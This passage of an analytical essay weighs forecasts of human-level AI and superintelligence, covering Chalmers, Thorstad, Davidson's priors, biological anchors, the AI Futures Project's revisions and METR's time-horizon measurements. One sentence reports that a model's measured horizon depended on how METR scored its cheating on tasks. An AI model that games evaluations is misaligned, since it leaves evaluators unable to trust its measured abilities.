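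The second argument is weaker than it looks because, as Chalmers acknowledges, evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. If intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced it. Our existence shows that intelligence is possible, but it is little evidence of how difficult it was to produce.

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue in their book that human-level AI is impossible, accept that the mind is physical. In their paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that this doesn't make human-level AI possible, because nobody will ever obtain the mathematical models a computer would need.

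Much of Landgrebe and Smith's case depends on a distinction between ergodic and non-ergodic processes. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one good round and one bad round leave a player with 90% of what she had, so a typical player loses about 5% a round and slowly goes broke. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic too, and that the situations a system will meet are never drawn from the same distribution as its training data, so success in training doesn't guarantee success later.

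Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee a machine trained on past data will cope with a different future, but that doesn't make it impossible. People also learn from a past that differs from their future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to such situations without preparation, and call this ability intelligence, so they need a reason why a computer can't do the same. Their reason is again that no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as a brain. But engineers can train a network to do some of the brain's work without describing the brain mathematically. Tests can then show how well such a network copes with new situations.

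Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training. They say Apple's puzzle experiments already make this obvious, but those experiments mostly showed that models make mistakes in long procedures. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't have been in Claude's training data, and agents that could run their code solved nearly every problem in some programming languages they had hardly seen. These results don't refute the strongest version of the prediction, since mathematics and programming are much tidier than ordinary life.

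Landgrebe and Smith also reject brain emulation. They argue that a physicist would need the exact equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as a description of the brain's surroundings. But an emulation doesn't have to match any particular brain exactly, since a person whose particles started in slightly different places would still be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open environment, but the same is true of every human being.

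To their credit, Landgrebe and Smith don't use AI's failures as proof of their thesis. They devote several pages to faulty and contaminated benchmarks, but say that these problems don't support it.

The brain's existence doesn't show that a machine could be *more* intelligent than people, or that the successor to language models will arrive this century. Chalmers thinks emulation might stop at human level, because beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately gives a better copy of the same mind.

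### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers bases his argument for AI beyond human level on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't produce more intelligent children by getting better at it. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, developers should be able to produce something more intelligent soon afterwards. Even if brain emulation came first, he expects fast emulated researchers would help find an extendible method.

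He next argues that a more intelligent machine would be better at designing machines, and its successor better still, until one is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. This step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. With a 10% gain in every generation, intelligence would reach a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations. If the gain instead started at 10% and halved with each generation, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

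Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by where they would break the argument:

- Structural obstacles. Humans might be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink as above.
- Correlation obstacles. Machines might get better and better at programming, say, without improving at science or politics.
- Defeaters, which stop people or machines from using an ability they have. These are disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of desire to build such systems, and active prevention.

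He thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near the upper limit, and he considers disinclination and prevention the most likely defeaters. Current AI failures are almost no evidence about either defeater, because a model's misreading of a building plan doesn't make a nuclear war or a treaty against superintelligence more likely. The failures bear mainly on the correlation obstacles, since they show that a system can be very good at mathematics and poor at something else.

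In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He conceded that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that this should change people's expectations.

Thorstad (2024) attacks the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers's only evidence for the thesis is the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that using Turing as evidence confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not invent a computer.

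Thorstad invokes the general rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. A single slow component can also limit the speed of a whole system. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time shrinks to nothing and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical limits can slow growth too, such as the amount of energy a chip can take without overheating.

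These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will follow human-level AI within days or months, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it will ever follow. Thorstad doesn't claim otherwise. He disputes that machines will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and grants for the sake of argument that they may approach human intelligence. He calculates that growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. That is far too slow for an intelligence explosion, but it would eventually produce superintelligence if the growth continued.

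Diminishing returns don't always produce a ceiling, either. If each generation's gain in intelligence were 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would grow without limit, though it would take more than 600 generations to double. So two people can agree that returns diminish and still disagree about whether machines will eventually far exceed us.

His example of computer chips shows another way round the problem. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at the same pace because companies spent so much more on research. If AI systems can do research, developers could increase the research effort enormously by running more copies. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the problem and not because of who is working on it. He is right about that, but the pace depends on whether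 effort grows faster than productivity falls. (Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research belong to a later section.)

Thorstad's remaining argument is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Each extra 400 points on the usual rating scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that changing the measure of intelligence can make the same argument succeed or fail. Linear gains in rating were still enough for chess programs to become far stronger than any human player.

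### Is there one thing called intelligence?

Pinker objects to the idea of a scale that runs from animals through people to superintelligence. In a passage Alexander quotes, he argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that we don't need a perfect scale to compare things that differ greatly. He cites a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a person because a thing can be tall but thin, or heavy but short, even though a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. He also has some evidence that AI abilities are correlated. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between models' scores on benchmarks as varied as grammar, trivia and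 software engineering.

That finding supports Alexander less than he suggests. Models with more computing power and data tend to be better at everything their developers train them for, which would by itself produce a strong common factor. The finding also concerns differences between models, so it can't show that a skill they are all poor at, such as controlling a robot, will catch up. Alexander accepts that current abilities are uneven but expects machines to pass us even at their weakest skills if they keep improving, which is likely only if those skills are among the ones that keep improving.

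Yudkowsky and Soares concede more to Pinker in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another online supplement to their book. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that greater intelligence may run into plateaus and bottlenecks. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. The comparison shows that a large overall lead is possible without a single scale, but not that such a lead over humans is possible.

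Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to make Pinker's point mathematically. He argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined unless it states which tasks count, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. A system can qualify on one mix of tasks and fail on a slightly different one. He also proves that no algorithm can reliably certify that a system is generally intelligent, which is a problem for any AI that would have to verify its own intelligence before improving itself. But a system can have an ability that nobody can certify, and developers already use testing to improve their models at programming without proving that the models are good at it.

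Defining superintelligence by comparison with the best humans avoids much of this difficulty, because the comparison covers only tasks that people do. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about a theorem that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. They argue that an algorithm could still do better than any human in every situation a human would ever meet.

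Pinker's point about observation and experiment is more useful for forecasting than the rest of his argument. However intelligent a machine is, it can't deduce the side effects of a new drug from first principles and would have to wait for a trial, which may take years. Such waits could delay superintelligence if building it requires knowledge that only slow experiments can provide. They are no reason to expect machines to stay below human level permanently, since human scientists have to wait for the same trials.

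## How to learn from slow progress and from years without success

The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and human-level AI was one of its aims from the start. Seventy years later, nobody has built it. Sceptics rightly treat this as evidence, but it could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what someone expected in 1956.

To judge how much years without success should lower a forecast, we can use the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If we knew the hazard rate exactly, we would learn nothing from failed years. A fair die that hasn't shown a six in ten throws, for example, still has a one-in-six chance of showing one on the next. Failed years lower a forecast only because we don't know how hard the problem is, and each failure makes it less likely that the problem is easy.

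The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for such cases. Suppose that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). A more general version lets people choose their own starting point:

chance of success next year = 1/(F + n)

Here 1/F is the chance of success in the first year, so Laplace's rule is the case where F is 2. To get the chance of failing for m more years, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a simple formula:

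chance of success within m years = m/(F + n + m − 1)

The table applies it to the 74 years after 1956, as seen from 1956, and to the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. Every column but the last assumes that human-level AI is possible. The last column starts from an assumed 10% chance in 1956 that it is impossible, and shows what that chance should be now.

| First-year chance | Success within 74 years, seen from 1956 | Success within 74 years, seen from 2026 | A 10% chance of "impossible" becomes |
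| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 99% | 51% | 89% |
| 1/50 | 60% | 38% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 20% | 17% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 7% | 6% | 11% |

Seventy years without success should greatly surprise someone who started with a 1/2 chance of success per year, but they should barely change the forecast of someone who started at 1/300, because she expected them. A low forecast today therefore comes mostly from a low starting estimate.

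The last column matters for the eventual forecast. In this model, success always comes eventually if it is possible, so years without success can lower the eventual forecast only by making it more likely that human-level AI is impossible. Someone who thought human-level AI would be easy should now suspect that it can't be done. For someone who expected it to take centuries, the eventual forecast falls only from 90% to 88%.

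Under the formula, even a good forecaster's predicted date can recede. After n failed years, the median wait is F + n − 1 more years. Each additional failed year therefore moves the median date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the problem looks harder.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule is a poor starting point for AI. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that it implies the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

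Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, kept the general formula but chose the first-year chance by looking at four reference classes:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he suggests a 25% chance of success within a century, or a first-year chance of about 1/300. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50.
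- Technologies that transform work and society. If history contains two of these, the first-year chance should be below 1/130.
- Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. He counts about ten and doubts that even one will arrive per decade, which suggests a limit of 1/100.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians solve an open one with a chance of about 1/170 a year.

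He considers all four arguments weak, and the conjectures the least relevant. His preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, which gives a 4% chance, as of 2020, of human-level AI by 2036. After combining several versions of the model and giving some weight to the possibility that human-level AI will never happen, he arrives at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 are 1% and 18%.

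One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, called the model useless because it has no clear "first trial" and nobody could give that trial's chance of success. Davidson defends the model by saying it needn't be literally true. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These give much lower yearly chances of success at first, but after a few decades they agree with the simple model to within a factor of two, because nobody knows how many steps remain.

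A bigger limitation is that Davidson deliberately ignores everything about AI except the effort put in and the lack of final success. Someone using only his model wouldn't change their forecast if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, or if one couldn't count mugs. So his 8% is a prior to combine with such evidence. It is most useful against people who claim that seventy years of failure alone justify a forecast near zero. Davidson finds that a forecast much below 5% by 2036 would require them to have believed in 1956 that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

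### What counts as an attempt?

If researchers had no machine capable of running a human-level program in a given year, their failure to build one that year is little evidence about whether such a program exists. Counting calendar years without success gives 1960 the same weight as 2025, even though computers were far less powerful in 1960.

Davidson shows that counting every year without success equally can badly distort a forecast. People have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years, so someone could start counting in 5000 BC. The chance of success by 2036 then falls to about 0.2%, almost regardless of the chance assigned to the first year. But technology hardly changed in most of those years. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate returns to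 between 1% and 7%.

He then counts attempts in two other ways instead of by year. The first treats each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one attempt. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while the number of papers on AI grew by about 11%, so attempts at AI have accumulated unusually fast. Counting this way raises his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. The second treats each 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest system so far as one attempt, and raises the estimate to about 15%.

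Much of that last increase comes from starting the count later. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that developers would have to run a human-level program for at least two weeks to get it working, which would take about 10²¹ operations. The largest run grew by nearly 18 factors of ten from a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to OpenAI's GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. On this guess, runs were too small to produce a human-level program for roughly the first 15 of those factors of ten, so failures count as evidence only from a few years before 2020.

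Ajeya Cotra had used similar quantities in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system, then asked when falling prices, better algorithms and bigger budgets would let someone afford it. Her estimates of the computing needed are known as biological anchors. The lowest was about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest was about 10⁴¹, her estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which were based on training neural networks about as powerful as the brain. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

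Yudkowsky criticized this approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The amount a computer needs depends on the algorithm, and the algorithm that eventually works may not have been invented yet. In 1988, Hans Moravec used brain comparisons to predict computers with human-level power by 2010, but computing power alone wasn't enough to produce human-level AI.

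Yudkowsky's objection is strong against any precise date. The anchors span 17 factors of ten, so the date depends largely on how they are weighted, which Cotra had to decide by judgment. But we can still learn something when AI passes an anchor without reaching human level. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4, trained in 2022, used about 20 times the computation of the childhood anchor, and it was not human-level. This is evidence that a childhood's worth of computation is not enough with current algorithms, but almost no evidence about the larger anchors. The objection also doesn't favour sceptics, since a better algorithm could need much less computation than a brain, and Yudkowsky himself suspected that 2050 was too late an estimate.

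Computing-based models now tend to give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, puts these models' central estimates in the 2030s. It warns that the field has almost no forecasts with known outcomes by which to judge such models.

### What happens when the growth stops

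If attempts depend on growth in computing and research, the yearly chance of success should fall when that growth slows. This is the best reason to think the next few years matter more than a similar period later on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in the computing used for training has a 10% chance of producing superintelligence. If computing grows fourfold every year, the chance is about 6% a year. If growth slows to 1.4-fold, the chance drops to about 1.5% a year. Four years of fast growth would give a 22% chance of superintelligence, and the ten years of slow growth after them only 14%. If the fast years pass without success, we should also lower the 10% estimate, which reduces the later chances further.

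Training runs can't keep growing at the recent pace for long. A run that cost $1 billion in 2026 and tripled in price every year would cost more than $2 trillion by 2033, which is more than almost any government spends in a year. In 2024 Epoch AI examined the limits set by electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to travel between chips, and concluded that the largest runs could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, reaching some 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Electricity and chip supply were the tightest limits. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that computing and the research workforce would both become hard to keep expanding around 2028 to 2032. These estimates depend on investors continuing to pay, and Mother Jones notes that the money and computing behind recent gains are not certain to continue. Growth will therefore probably slow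 around 2030, possibly earlier if investors lose confidence.

The AI Futures Project gives slower growth in computing and human labour as one reason its forecasts spread so widely over later dates. So it is consistent to give superintelligence a good chance of arriving by 2032 and to expect a wait of decades if it hasn't come by then.

Better algorithms could weaken this argument by reducing the computing needed. Davidson cites an OpenAI finding that the computing needed to match a given score on ImageNet fell 44-fold in seven years. AI systems that do research could also weaken it by replacing some of the missing growth in human researchers. But if neither happens and the years of fast growth end without success, people who expect superintelligence should lower their probability that it arrives by any given date a lot. They should lower their probability that it ever arrives by less, because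 slow growth still adds attempts. Critics shouldn't count the same slowdown twice, first as a reason to expect fewer attempts and then as new evidence that AI is hard.

### Two winters and a disappointing launch

AI has had two periods of disappointment and lost funding, called AI winters. The first came in the mid-1970s. A 1966 report had found machine translation slower and worse than human translation, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had failed to deliver on its promises. Britain and the American military cut their funding. Programs that encoded experts' rules revived the field in the early 1980s, but the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and a second winter lasted into the 1990s.

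Anyone who concluded in 1974 that human-level AI wouldn't come within 20 years was right. The failures before each AI winter were evidence of difficulty, because well-funded researchers had tried and missed their own targets. Slow progress during the winters is weaker evidence, because it was partly due to funders having stopped paying for research, and researchers made few attempts. Pessimism during the winters was also a poor guide to which methods would eventually work. In 1989, early in the second winter, LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using the same basic method that trains today's largest models.

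GPT-5 was a much smaller disappointment. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many users had expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Yet METR measured its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with roughly an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier. At that rate, the time horizon doubles about every six months, slightly faster than METR's long-run trend. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so it wouldn't count as a new attempt if attempts are measured by increases in training computing.

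A model that matches the trend can still be a reason to forecast a later date. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, explained that month that he had moved his date later because, before 2025, he had thought progress might suddenly run far ahead of the trend, and GPT-5 made that less likely. This update is sound but modest, and it applies only to people who had thought such a jump fairly likely.

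Two recent pessimistic judgments about AI were reversed within months. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, a personal blog, describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and put human-level AI about a decade away, then wrote in December that new coding agents were transforming his profession. The podcaster Rob Wiblin concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, and admitted about two months later that he had been wrong. Better coding agents don't refute Karpathy's ten-year estimate, though, because he changed his mind about programming, and the date of human-level AI depends on much else.

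### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

According to Twyman, the AI Futures Project's lengthening forecasts contributed to the pessimism of that period. These forecasts are a good test of how to learn from slow progress because the group publishes its dates and reasons. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent by about the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's had already moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

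The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.

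| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models published with the scenario |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | On-trend progress; corrected errors; a study in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
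| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods of estimation |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The percentages in the last row are a range for the whole team.

Outsiders read too much into the 2025 delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a slip of about three years, to 2034 for superintelligence. The group complained that such articles compared its old most likely year with a new model's output, and that the model's default settings were Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's. Marcus concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that human-level AI is not coming before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. But someone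 whose median is "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" still thinks there is a fair chance it arrives in 2028.

### Were the moves proportionate?

The forecasts moved later in 2025 partly because progress was slow and partly because the forecasters changed how they modeled it. The group later estimated that actual progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI overtakes top experts about two and a half years after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take nearly four years, until early 2029. Kokotajlo's median moved further, to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Much of the additional delay came from the new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. That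 change may have been a good correction, but most of it wasn't based on how AI had performed in 2025.

Even the 65% is debatable. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a critic said it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of work from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that the grade understated later progress because its starting estimate of the speed-up, made before METR's study of programmers, had been too high.

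The shift in April 2026 is easier to defend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long AI time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years of work to one. Suppose models started from one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years would take about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. The lower requirement shortens this by another six months. Together, these changes could account for up to about two years, and his date for automated coding moved by about a year and a half. Most of the shift came from measurements, although he lowered the requirement because of how impressive he found one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

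By August the forecast dates had moved little. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough to automate coding.

The November move was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, will probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's report that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below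 4%.

When a report contradicts a forecast this strongly, one of them is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A 4% prior that the speed-up is real would then rise to 20%. Someone who only half trusted the model might have started at 12% and would end at 45%. A large update is right in both cases, but there is still a good chance that the speed-up is smaller than reported.

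Lifland and colleagues add the caveat "if they're right", but several of their calculations assume the 1.7 is correct. When they keep only the runs of their model that match it, the median date for the superhuman researcher becomes February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods use METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so they are far from independent, and their agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. The November move seems to be in the right direction, but public evidence probably doesn't justify its size. The title of their post, that it looks like the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after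 all", is as overconfident as Marcus's verdict a year earlier.

The group's eventual forecast, that superintelligence will be built, rightly stayed the same throughout these revisions.

Kokotajlo's past dates also suggest that he tends to update too slowly. Yudkowsky's rule about expected evidence implies that good forecasters can't predict the direction of their own next revision. Since 2018, his median has moved earlier four times in a row, then later four times, then earlier three times. If each direction were a coin toss, so few reversals would occur only about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence, because some of the early dates are reconstructions, the milestones varied, and a median should drift later while nothing happens. But Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the November revisions. He argues that forecasters should have made many of them before METR's report came out, because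 Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months.

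## How to project from present abilities to future ones

The AI Futures Project's November dates depend mostly on two of METR's findings: time horizons keep growing exponentially, and AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Both come mainly from tasks whose results are easy to check. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is much less capable at ordinary research work, and may be improving at it more slowly. If so, a forecast based on METR's tasks will give dates that are too early, and the error will be larger if the gap is growing.

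### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The method has four steps:

1. People with the right expertise do a set of software and reasoning tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
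3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length of task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR reads off an 80% horizon in the same way.

The curve is logistic, which means that every doubling of a task's length divides the model's odds of success by the same number. In symbols, with h for the 50% horizon and t for the time a person needs,

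odds of success = (h/t)ᵇ

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points make b about 0.58, so each doubling of length divides the odds by 1.5. The model would complete about 60% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and about 40% of those that take nearly ten. It would already fail one in five at 27 minutes. So it is misleading to say that a model with a five-hour horizon "can do five-hour tasks".

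Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same distance. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but its growth has been faster recently. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. For the November update, Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a current horizon of about a working week for the best models.

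Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, had already estimated tenfold annual growth but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. (A company can multiply a small part of its budget much more easily than a large one.) The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

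A working week is 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the horizon has to grow fiftyfold to go from a week to a year. That is 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the November rate and end in mid-2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take until early 2030. These dates are not forecasts of superintelligence, only extrapolations of when AI would succeed half the time at year-long tasks of the kind METR tests.

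### How reliable the trend is

The horizons of the newest models are very uncertain because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for them. In January its suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was put at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's depended almost entirely on how METR scored its cheating.

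The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate.

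An error that grows with task difficulty would be more serious. For instance, if METR's most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

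A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do takes more improvement at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of an hour. Some of the fast growth in those years therefore happened because longer tasks were barely harder, not because AI got better. This is no reason to discount the growth since early 2025, because above 30 minutes Fithian's curve is close to METR's straight line.

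I think the evidence supports the claim that models' time horizons on this kind of task double about every three to five months, but it isn't precise enough to give a particular model's horizon to the nearest hour.

### Steady progress that looks like a standstill

The same progress can look very different on a logarithmic scale and in raw scores. Suppose a model has to get 100 steps right in a row, and that developers halve its error rate every year. (The numbers are invented.)

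| Year | Chance of an error at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 78% |

The model improves by the same factor every year, but its score barely moves in the first year, then climbs more than 20 points in each of the third and fourth years. A critic who drew a straight line through the first two scores would put a 50% success rate 29 years away, but the model reaches it in less than three. Someone who started watching in year 2 might announce a breakthrough. By year 5 the gains are shrinking because the score can't go above 100%, and another critic could report that progress has stalled.

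Scores on Winograd schemas could stay near chance for years and then jump to 90% if models were making gradual progress that the scores didn't show. A flat score is better evidence that a limitation will last if a finer measure, such as errors per step, is also flat.

The logarithmic scale is not necessarily the right one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. If that is right, the claims that "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" both depend partly on the chosen measure.

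A forecaster can reduce this problem by predicting when a concrete event will happen, such as an agent finishing a month-long project without help, and by checking which scale has given the best predictions so far. The time horizon has predicted well, since its trend line has stayed fairly straight for seven years. The line could still bend when growth in computing slows, probably around 2030.

### METR's study at Anthropic

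If AI speeds up AI research, the trend in AI abilities should steepen. METR looked for signs of this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

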